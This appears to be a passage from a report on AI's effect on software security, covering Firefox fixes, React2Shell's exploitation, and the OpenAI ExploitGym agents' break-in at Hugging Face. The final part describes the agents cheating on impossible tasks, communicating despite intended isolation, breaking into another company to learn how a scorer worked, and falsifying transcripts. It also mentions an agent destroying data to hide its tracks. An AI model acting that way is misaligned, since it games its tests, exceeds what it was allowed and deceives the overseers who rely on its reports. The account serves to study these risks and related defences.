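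Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, so the policy makes sense only for flaws that would be of little use to them.

### How Firefox fixed 271 flaws in one release

In April, Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox browser, which fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

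Mozilla was fast largely because it owns the code, so its engineers can change it without waiting for an outside volunteer to read a report, and because it already had machines that test Firefox by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the team built its AI agents on top of these machines. An agent that suspected a flaw had to write a test case and run it, and it dropped the idea if Firefox did not misbehave.

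As a result, false reports take up computer time instead of people's time. Mozilla's system also removed duplicates, sent each bug to the right engineers and tracked the fix until release. All April releases together contained 423 security fixes, according to a summary by daily.dev.

Mozilla, a non-profit's company with far less money than Google or Microsoft, fixed more serious flaws in one release than the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had fixed by late May. Its team had been working around the clock since February, so the 271 fixes in that release were more than a week's work. Mozilla also counted the flaws it had fixed, whereas Anthropic's dashboard includes every flaw its models suspect, but the gap is too large for this difference in counting to explain.

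### AI that writes the patches

If people can't write fixes fast enough, AI models might write them instead. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, the contest with planted flaws, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. A repair had to stop the attack without breaking the program's normal functions.

DARPA announced that the seven finalists had together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. Writing a plausible fix was already fast and cheap by then, with a patch taking about 45 minutes and a task costing about $152 on average.

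A patch that would pass in a contest may not satisfy maintainers, who need code that fits the rest of the program and that they can still understand years later. Many of the 45 reports to curl came with a suggested patch. Stenberg found that a few were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. The patch in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about, and a tired volunteer might have accepted it.

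Companies that scan their own code have moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, 30 times the open-source rate. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing code they owned, as Mozilla did. It does not say how serious the flaws were or how many proposed patches customers rejected.

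A person must still approve every patch that Claude Security proposes. This rule is reasonable for now, but it means AI shortens the time spent writing patches and leaves the review in place. By Amdahl's law, if writing took 60% of a maintainer's time per flaw and reviewing took 40%, instant patches would make the maintainer at most 2.5 times as fast.

### Do flaws run out?

This effort is easier to justify if software has a limited number of flaws, because each fix then leaves fewer for attackers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all".

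Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who later worked on Firefox, had doubted this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He studied public records of flaws in several operating systems and found no clear sign that people discovered fewer flaws as the software aged. There might be so many flaws that finding a few hundred made no real difference.

In that case, looking for flaws could even do harm. An attacker would be unlikely to come across the particular flaw that a defender had found, while the patch would reveal it to everybody. Rescorla's comparison comes down to this condition for finding and publishing a flaw:

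**p × (C_secret + C_public) > C_public**

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. C_secret is the damage from attacks while only the attacker knows about the flaw, and C_public is the damage after the flaw becomes public, to people who have not yet installed the patch. The left side is the expected damage if the defender never looks, and the right side is the damage if the defender finds the flaw and publishes a fix. If C_secret is $3 million and C_public is $1 million, finding the flaw is worthwhile only if p is above 25%.

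Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced flaws in OpenBSD through 15 versions and 7.5 years, and worked out when each flaw had entered the code. This let them separate old code from new, which matters because new code brings new flaws and can hide any improvement in the old. People reported fewer flaws in the original code over time, but progress was slow. Half of the flaws in that code took at least 2.6 years to be reported, and 62% of all the flaws reported during the study were already in the original code.

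In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw dates from around the start of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went undiscovered throughout that period and for two decades afterwards. A falling rate of discovery may therefore mean only that people have found most of the flaws their current methods can find.

In Firefox, too, a stronger model led to 12 times as many fixes two versions later, so the earlier 22 were a poor guide to how many flaws remained. Yet Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. If that remains true for stronger models, there may be no flaws that only a machine can understand, and Holley's hope becomes more plausible, though a few months of results from one browser can't establish it.

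The curl figures suggest that serious flaws could become rare well before flaws in general do. By late November, Stenberg's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, even though people had been checking curl for almost 30 years. But all five from the 45-report batch were of low severity. Stenberg estimates that rewriting curl in a language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of the 81.

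AI has probably raised p since Rescorla wrote, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws. Stenberg assumed that somebody else would have reported the 45 problems in curl if Anthropic had not. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, equal to about 9% of the 202 flaws then marked as fixed, within a few months. This rough figure counts discoveries by defenders rather than attackers, but attackers have access to capable models too.

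New code sets a limit on how far this can go. Suppose that developers add n flaws a year and that defenders remove a share r of all existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles where additions equal removals:

**number of flaws = n / r**

If a program gains 100 new flaws a year and 20% of its flaws are removed each year, the total settles at 500. Removing 50% a year lowers the total to 200, but never to zero. Catching half of the new flaws before release would then halve it to 100. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to check for flaws before release.

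### When attackers search harder too

This section has so far treated attackers' effort as fixed. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both attackers and defenders put more effort into finding software flaws. In its model, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

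In a simplified version of the reasoning, a program has 1,000 flaws, and each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of the other. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which is 1,000 × p × (1 − p) on average. Attackers have 90 flaws to use when each side finds 10% of them, 250 at 50%, and 90 again at 90%, because defenders have then found almost everything.

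The assumption that defenders fix whatever they find does not fit Glasswing. If they fix only a share f, the formula becomes 1,000 × p × (1 − fp):

| Share of their finds that defenders fix | Both sides find 10% | Both find 50% | Both find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 250 | 90 |
| 50% | 95 | 375 | 495 |
| 12%, as for reported open-source flaws in November | 99 | 470 | 803 |

In this simple model, better searching eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix only 12%, every improvement in the AI models that both sides use leaves attackers with more flaws to exploit.

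The 12% will rise as maintainers work through the reports, and attackers do not search every program as thoroughly as Anthropic does. Attackers and defenders also find the same flaws more often than the model assumes. This helps defenders who fix flaws quickly, because they remove the ones attackers are most likely to discover, but it does not help those with a backlog. VulnCheck raised the same worry in June, asking how many of the waiting flaws attackers would find and use before Anthropic got to them.

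Attackers may therefore gain in some programs and defenders in others. A browser maker that fixes nearly everything it finds is in the first row of the table, and better AI models should make its product safer. A small library with one overworked maintainer is closer to the last row, even though a bank or a hospital may depend on it as much as on the browser. The model also leaves out the patch gap, the delay before users install a fix.

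## React2Shell: the race between exploitation and installing a patch

Releasing a patch starts a race between attackers who study it and the people who have to install it. React2Shell, a vulnerability in widely used website software, became public along with its patch on 3 December 2025. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were trying to exploit it within hours. About a week later, half of the exposed systems still lacked the patch. In April 2026, investigators described an AI-assisted campaign that had used the flaw to get into more than 900 companies.

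### One request, no password

React is free software for building web pages. A newer part of it, React Server Components, runs some of a page's code on the website's server instead of in the visitor's browser, so the server has to decode messages from outside. The vulnerable versions did not check these messages properly, so an attacker could send one that made the server run the attacker's own code.

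Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) explains that an attacker could exploit the flaw with a single request, without logging in, and against the default settings. The flaw received 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale. Many developers had the affected code without choosing it, because popular tools for building websites, such as Next.js, include it.

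### From the report to the first attacks

According to React (2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, Facebook's owner, on 29 November. The React team had a fix by 1 December and spent the next two days testing it and helping hosting companies prepare to block attacks. It then released the patch and announced the flaw on the same day.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) soon saw Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, two groups linked to Chinese state interests, trying to exploit the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attackers testing for the flaw on a large scale within hours. Some of these early attempts probably failed, because a working exploit became public only about 30 hours after the patch. Rapid7 confirmed that exploit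 on the afternoon of 4 December, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

| Date | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Patch and announcement; attack attempts begin | 0 |
| 4 December | First working public exploit | 1 |
| 5 December | CISA confirms exploitation and gives US federal agencies until 26 December to patch | 2 |
| 8 December | Reports of at least 30 organisations compromised | 5 |
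| 11 December | CISA's deadline is now 12 December; React announces two more flaws | 8 |
| Mid-December | More than 60 known victims and nearly 200 working public exploits | About 14 |
| April 2026 | Investigators describe a campaign with more than 900 confirmed break-ins | Over 120 |

### Who got in, and what they did

Google saw at least five Chinese espionage groups using the flaw, along with criminals and attackers it linked to Iran, according to CyberScoop's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high*. Two security companies, Sysdig and Unit 42, also reported North Korean involvement, but Sophos considered the evidence insufficient in *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*.

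Most of the malicious payloads Microsoft saw were coin miners, programs that use the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. Other attackers planted backdoors or stole the keys to cloud and AI accounts. In one attack on 5 December, criminals started their ransomware within a minute of getting in. Microsoft found several hundred compromised machines, but most of the successful exploits it recorded came from security testers, so counts of exploitation overstate the number of crimes.

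*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for responding to computer attacks, describes attacks on one server. The first intruder installed a coin miner on the afternoon of 5 December. Over the next 28 hours, other intruders added a second miner, a backdoor, a tool for controlling the server through a relay network, and a remote-control program. More than 100 internet addresses sent the server suspicious requests in three days.

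On the evening of 7 December, someone replaced the site's page with a warning in four languages to install the patch. A user reported it, and the owner learned of the break-in 54 hours after it began. Without the defacement, the owner might have remained unaware for much longer. Installing the patch at that point would have closed the original way in but left the backdoors in place.

### What AI added

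In the first days, AI made it harder to tell which exploits worked. VulnCheck reviewed exploits posted on code-sharing sites and found a "staggering" amount of fake, broken, malicious and AI-generated code. A company that tests its own website with a faulty exploit may wrongly conclude that the site is safe. But by mid-December VulnCheck had confirmed more public exploits for React2Shell than for any other vulnerability, so attackers had little need for an AI model to write another.

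*AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) describes a program that the security company Darktrace caught on a decoy server. The program searched the internet for vulnerable sites and installed a cryptocurrency miner on them. Its code had unusually thorough comments and was labelled as being for education and research, which suggests that someone had persuaded an AI model to write it. The code also contained a note not to change the exploit itself, so the attacker may have pasted in a working public exploit and had the model build the rest.

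The attacker had infected 91 machines and earned about £5. The daily income was £1.33, or roughly one and a half pence per machine. Bill and Jones call the case proof that AI has made cybercrime more accessible. The case is good evidence that an attacker with little skill can now get into many machines, but also that doing so may bring in almost no money.

A more capable operator gained much more from the same flaw. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an unsecured server from which the operator had scanned millions of targets. A program on the server broke into vulnerable websites, copied the configuration files where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent the operator a one-line summary of each victim. The operator then concentrated on the most valuable victims, mainly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. Online storage used in the operation held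 more than 30,000 configuration files with distinct names from 10 to 21 April 2026. The server also held bank details, tax records and Social Security numbers from a tax advice firm.

The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, to find out why the scanner missed targets, review its results and plan improvements. The recorded uses of AI were therefore mostly maintenance. The operator had opened an earlier storage account in September 2025, before React2Shell was public, and the scanner handled the flaw in one interchangeable module. Someone who already has a system like this can start using a new exploit very quickly, with or without AI.

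OffSeq's *React2Shell Exploited in Large-Scale Credential Harvesting Campaign* summarises a similar operation that collected passwords and keys from more than 750 systems. The victims' total losses from React2Shell are unknown, and much of the harm may come later, when criminals use or sell what they stole.

### How a patch gives the flaw away

An attacker can work out an exploit from a patch by comparing the program's code before and after the change. The altered lines point to the mistake, and the public announcement usually gives the type of flaw and the affected versions. The attacker then looks for an input that the old code mishandles and builds an attack around it. This takes skill, so many attackers used to wait until a researcher published a working example.

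AI models can do much of this work. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a researcher who had GPT-4 analyse the patches for a flaw in remote-login software and write an exploit. One of the two authors did the same for several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the programs' change history. Both models were far weaker than those of late 2026, when Google warned that attackers' AI systems were turning updates into exploits without human help.

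The React team hid the fix among other changes in a patch of about 700 lines to slow attackers down. Miggo's *Red Herrings and AI Slop* attributes the 30-hour delay before the first public exploit to this tactic, and reports that it confused both Miggo's own researchers and the language models people were using. Better models may be harder to confuse this way.

A patch can also lead people to other flaws in nearby code. While trying to get around the React2Shell fix, researchers found two more flaws, which React (2025) announced on 11 December. Neither let an attacker run code, but everyone who had already updated had to update again.

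Faster exploit writing harms defenders even if nobody finds a single new flaw. For one system,

**time exposed to attack = time to installation − time to exploitation**

The time attackers take to get an exploit and the time a company takes to install the patch are both counted from the patch's release. If the company installs the patch first, its exposure is zero. Suppose it takes 14 days to install the patch. If attackers have an exploit on day 10, the company is exposed for 4 days. If AI lets them have it on day 1, the company is exposed for 13 days, more than three times as long, even though it is no slower to install the patch.

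More companies are also vulnerable at the start of the attacks. If companies patch half of the remaining systems every ten days, 93% are still vulnerable on day 1 and 50% on day 10.

AI could have saved attackers only about a day on React2Shell, because they were already exploiting it quickly. It could save them far more time on ordinary flaws, which they often don't exploit until weeks or months after the patch is released.

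### What the measurements count

Discussing React2Shell, Dan Perez of Google told CyberScoop that "exploitation timelines are shrinking from weeks to hours." He was talking about the fastest attacks, so his statement is consistent with VulnCheck's median exploitation timeline of 80 days for the first half of 2026.

| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation, for exploited flaws only | Median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
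| Darktrace's decoy for React2Shell | Time from putting a vulnerable server online to the first attack on it | Two minutes |
| Wiz, December 2025 | Publicly reachable systems still open to React2Shell about a week after the patch | Half |
| UK government survey, 2025 | Businesses with a rule to install security updates within two weeks | 32% |

VulnCheck's median depends on when investigators notice an attack, so better detection would shorten it even if attackers were no faster. The number of flaws exploited within a month hardly changed, so the median must have fallen mainly because attackers exploited other flaws sooner, after one to four months.

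A median also gives every flaw the same weight. Suppose attackers first use each of nine minor flaws after 80 days, and a tenth, in software on millions of websites, after one day. The median is 80 days, but a company that planned on having 80 days to patch would be much too late for the flaw most likely to hurt it.

The two-minute decoy result in *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) measures how soon attackers reach a newly connected machine, not how soon they learn to exploit a flaw. Attackers were already scanning the internet when Darktrace set up the decoy.

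Patch installation is harder to measure because outsiders cannot see most of a company's systems. CyberScoop reported an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company, that half of the exposed resources remained unpatched. The monitoring group Shadowserver counted internet addresses that appeared vulnerable. On 8 December, ThaiCERT's *"React2Shell" Vulnerability Actively Exploited* (2025), from Thailand's cybersecurity agency, put the number at more than 77,000. Four days later, ThaiCERT's *React2Shell Vulnerability Crisis Escalates* (2025) put Shadowserver's count at over 165,000 addresses and 644,000 website names. A wider search probably explains the rise, since patched servers would not have become vulnerable again in such numbers.

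Particle News' *Google Links More State Groups to React2Shell as Wallet-Draining Attacks Spread* gives a later count of 116,000. If Shadowserver used the same method for both counts, the number fell by about 30%, but some owners may have taken their servers offline instead of patching them.

An average time to installation would also not show how many systems stay unpatched, and those are the ones that matter most to attackers. If 95% of companies patched in a day and the rest never did, the median would be one day, yet an automated scanner would still find the other 5%. The operator that the DFIR Report describes got into fewer than one in 2,000 of the targets scanned, many of which may not have used React. Because scanning takes so little effort, the operator could still find more than 900 victims.

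### Why organisations patch late

To update React, developers have to install the new version, rebuild each affected website and put it back online, and the change may break something else. Other protective changes can also cause trouble. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Cloudflare caused a widespread outage while trying to shield its customers from React2Shell. A company that tests a patch for a week before installing it may be avoiding a loss that is more likely than an attack.

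Some organisations leave flaws unpatched because they do not know which software they run. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted the credit reporting company Equifax, whose staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on some 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed about 11 weeks later. Murphy and Stone note that an earlier audit had recommended that the company get an accurate list of its systems and automatic patching tools.

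Customers may also have to wait for a supplier to release a patch. After Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, the makers of industrial control systems and network equipment had to put the corrected code into their own products, test them and release updates. This took weeks, and customers whose supplier had gone out of business never got an update. Hospitals faced a similar problem with old equipment in the WannaCry attack.

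Finally, many firms have nobody whose main job is security. In the UK survey, only 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Some firms could afford to do more but do not expect an attack.

### Organisations that relied on going unnoticed

Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge organizations", unlike the large technology companies that can spend heavily on defence and change quickly. They argue that the usual question of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more hardly applies to trailing-edge organizations, because it depends on the assumption that defenders respond when the danger rises.

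Neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble, because most weak firms were not worth a skilled attacker's time. AI lowers the cost of an attack and lets less skilled people carry one out. Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to become harder to identify, because AI-written tools may not show the habits that investigators use to recognise a group. Attackers can also turn patches into exploits sooner, so a firm that catches up with today's best practice may still install patches too slowly.

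AI could also help these firms, for example by finding forgotten servers or spotting unusual network traffic. But somebody has to connect the new tools to each firm's systems, which are all different. Murphy and Stone doubt that AI-written patches will help much, because software makers already produce most fixes in time and customers are slow to install them. That was true of React, whose team had a fix in two days, but Project Glasswing has since shown that many volunteer projects cannot keep up with the reports they receive.

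Murphy and Stone argue against waiting until attackers come, because security staff will be hardest to hire when many firms need them at once, and repairing years of neglect can take years. A firm also does not bear the whole loss from an attack, since customers suffer when criminals use their stolen details.

The campaigns of 2026 support the prediction that attacks would become cheaper and reach a wider range of victims. They offer less support for the prediction that attackers would be harder to identify. The operator with 900 victims had left a server open, and investigators found a personal Telegram account on it.

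Murphy and Stone make five proposals for firms and three for governments:

| Who acts | Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Give one senior person authority over security changes | Departments delay or argue |
| Firms | Set a target for getting critical patches onto every machine, and measure progress | Nobody knows how slow patching is |
| Firms | Keep a complete list of systems and software | Staff forget old machines |
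| Firms | Check suppliers' security record before buying | Suppliers are slow to patch |
| Firms | Use AI to review their own code, starting with anything open to the internet | Their own software has flaws |
| Governments | Let people sue a firm that loses their data after failing to meet a legal minimum standard | Firms do not pay for customers' losses |
| Governments | Provide or subsidise security audits and other services | Small firms lack expertise |
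| Governments | Fund defensive technology that firms can use cheaply | Few firms can develop their own |

Against React2Shell, the list of systems and the patching target would have helped most, and they work best together. A two-week target would have been too long, since intruders were on the Japanese server after two days. The right to sue would take years to change behaviour, and Murphy and Stone accept that it might not influence small firms, which may not know about it. Subsidised help is more promising for those firms.

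### Attackers first, defenders later?

Like the National Academies, Maschmeyer expects attackers to have a temporary advantage. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he attributes this to slow defenders, whose security rules often reward paperwork over protection. He expects large organisations to become harder to attack as they adopt AI. Until then, small and medium-sized firms are the most attractive targets.

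The arithmetic of the patch gap partly supports this order of events. When the time to exploitation is close to zero, attackers cannot shorten it any further, and exposure depends entirely on how quickly defenders install the patch. Any later improvement must then favour defenders. This applies only to flaws that have a patch, because attackers can still use zero-days, and defenders may not improve.

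*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, gives reasons attackers might keep their advantage. If the strongest AI remains expensive to run, a defender may not be able to afford it for every system, while an attacker can pick a few. At a hypothetical $100 per system, a company would pay $100,000 to check all 1,000 of its systems, while an attacker could check ten for $1,000. This is a serious problem for finding unknown flaws but a smaller one for patching, because installing a released fix does not require an expensive model.

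CNAS also points out that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can. An attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server can try another victim, but a hospital that lets an unsupervised agent install patches could lose its own records system. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep human checks, even though these slow them down.

Automatic updates avoid much of this delay when the supplier runs the software. Murphy and Stone note that suppliers can patch cloud services far faster than customers patch software on their own machines. According to the AWS advisory reposted in Rankiteo's *Amazon* (2025), customers of AWS's managed services did not need to do anything about React2Shell, but those who ran React themselves on rented servers had to update it.

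Hosting companies can also protect customers who have not patched by blocking requests that look like the exploit. This helps defenders because one company can shield a huge number of websites at once, including neglected ones. The React team had worked with hosting companies before announcing the flaw, so some protection was ready on the first day.

But React and AWS both told users to patch even if they had filters in place, since attackers can disguise their requests. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* found public exploits with features for getting past these filters. By January 2026 the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen more than 70,000 different versions of the attack, from over 8,000 internet addresses, according to Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026). Filters can give a company time to test the patch, but they are risky if the company then forgets to install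 it.

Governments can shorten patching deadlines. The Record's *Federal agencies now only have one more day to patch React2Shell bug* reports that CISA brought its deadline forward by two weeks and asked agencies to check for intruders after patching. An agency that patched on the new deadline would still have been open to attack for nine days after the patch came out, so checking for intruders mattered as much as the deadline. CISA's deadlines bind only federal agencies, but other organisations use them to judge how urgent a flaw is.

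Shorter patching deadlines most help organisations that already have the staff to meet them. Small firms would gain more from moving their websites to a service that patches for them, but they would then depend on a few large providers, and a mistake at one provider could take many firms offline at once.

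## Hugging Face: an attack by AI agents, and who gets defensive AI

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and the data for training and testing them. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on its systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests.

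### An attack to pass a test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. OpenAI found that most of the attack came from an internal research model, which it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

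METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments.

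Some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both thought at first that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected, so the agents could have cheated without breaking into Hugging Face.

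The researchers had good evidence of this motive because they could examine the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers also had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to other AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

According to OpenAI, the agents went from one compromised process to administrative control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with security tests. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace passwords and keys, but it has given no figure for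 the cost.

The damage could have been much worse. On 13 July the agents changed some of Hugging Face's private code and proposed adding the change to the main version, but nobody accepted it. Many organisations run software and models that they download from Hugging Face, so an attacker with the same access who wanted to spread malicious code would have been well placed to do so.

### Harm without a criminal

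Saxe, Florêncio and Herley explain why attacks are fewer than they could be by what attackers want, what they must spend or risk, and how readily they change their methods. These factors did not hold the agents back. The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about the test, and OpenAI paid for the computing without knowing what they were using it for. The attack did not require a criminal to choose the target, expect a profit, learn to use a new tool or risk arrest.

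*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists six kinds of attacker, all human: states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. The agents most resemble a well-meaning insider who causes damage by mistake, except that an insider damages their own employer and these agents also attacked another company.

The agents' goal still limited the harm. They were trying to pass a test, so they had no reason to encrypt files or sell data. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The NSA's aim of spying similarly limited the damage it did with EternalBlue, but nobody chose the agents' aim of deceiving the scorer, and another accidental goal could do more harm. In one of the retail attacks that Gambit described, an agent destroyed a company's data while trying to cover its tracks.

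OpenAI staff also made decisions that affected the outcome. On 27 June, before the attack, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was behaving strangely, and those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. It took the system offline, made repairs and restarted the security tests two days later. OpenAI then failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI now acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

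In the loss identity, the number of attempts usually depends on how many people want to attack. For accidents like this one, it depends on how many agents companies run and how often an agent strays from its task into somebody else's systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked were at most a few per cent. Ordinary agents should stray much less often, since they have safeguards and few are told to hack anything. But if companies ran ten million agents a day and one in a million broke into an outside system, there would be ten break-ins a day even with no criminals involved.

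Nobody has measured how often such incidents happen, but they are not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during a test, and Meta reported something similar, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). All these cases came to light because the companies looked for them and published what they found.

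It is also unclear whether the law can deter such accidents. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet. The student was convicted, but he had released the worm himself, so a prosecutor would find it harder to show that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

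The incident is an exception to the argument that attackers' aims and habits decide how much harm follows from AI, though its known losses are small so far. Card thieves and ransomware groups still have to find victims worth the trouble. But criminals' slow adoption of AI does not protect other people from mistakes made by companies that run powerful agents.

### Why the safeguards blocked the victim

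Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of AI, which sorted through its security alerts and picked out an important pattern. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then tried to find out what the intruder had done, first by giving the attack logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code.

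The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. They did in hours what would usually have taken days. They also didn't have to send the stolen passwords in the logs to another company, which would have been an advantage even if the commercial models had done the work.

Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes the open model as helping to fend off the attack. But Hugging Face mentions the refusals only when discussing its log analysis, so they probably delayed the investigation more than the defence. The delay seems to have been short, because few companies are better placed to set up a large open model quickly. A hospital or a small shop in the same position might have had no alternative.

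Refusals like these are hard to avoid because attackers and defenders send models the same requests. Exploit code may come from an investigator who wants to learn what it did to a server, or from a criminal who wants to learn why it failed. A request to find and fix the flaws in a program may come from a programmer, or from an attacker who can work backwards from the fixes to the flaws.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that defenders send 980 of every 1,000 requests to analyse attack code and attackers send the other 20. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and only 10% of the defenders' would block 18 requests from attackers and 98 from defenders. If the two groups send identical requests, no filter can distinguish them by content, and a provider has to answer both or refuse both unless it knows something about the person asking.

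Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. It does not see its experience as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### Three conditions of access

Who can use a capable model matters as much as what the model can do. Lohn distinguishes three conditions:

| Condition | Example | What the provider can do about misuse | Main problem for defenders |
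|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Mythos Preview, given only to selected organisations | Choose every user | Most defenders are left out |
| Weakly controlled | Commercial models sold to the public | Refuse requests, keep records, close accounts | Safeguards block legitimate work |
| Freely available | GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models | Almost nothing after release | Attackers have the same model |

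Access to a model can stay controlled because the model is expensive to run or because its maker keeps an important method secret. But Lohn points out that a better model gives no advantage in a task that a weaker one can do well enough. Weaker models were good enough to read attack logs and to break into many of the websites in the Cairn campaign. Controlled access therefore matters most for the hardest work, such as getting through a well-protected network.

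Companies that sell models to the public have less control than they appear to have. They can reject customers and keep records, but Lohn warns that they may have too many users to check, and that a user they reject can go to a less scrupulous company. Their control is still useful. Anthropic was able to close the accounts of the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which it could not have done if the group had been running an open-weight model.

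Verified-user programmes try to solve the problem of identical requests from attackers and defenders by checking who the user is. A security team that proves its identity gets a model that refuses fewer requests. Examples are Anthropic's access tiers, which replaced Project Glasswing's early access, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. In a letter of 13 May, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director to expand controlled access for "trusted defenders".

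OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its programme by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended (OpenAI, 2026). That may help with the next attack, but a company in the middle of an incident can't wait a week for approval. Verification works best for organisations that apply early, which tend to be those with a security team. Criminals can also steal or buy verified accounts, so the provider still has to monitor how people use them.

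Lohn mentions another arrangement that could suit incident response, in which a company supplies a closed model that runs on the customer's own computers. The supplier would decide who gets the model but could not easily see what they do with it. With such a model, Hugging Face could have kept its logs private and avoided the refusals. However, the supplier would have to trust the customer a great deal and prevent anyone from copying the model.

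### Two models withdrawn in one evening

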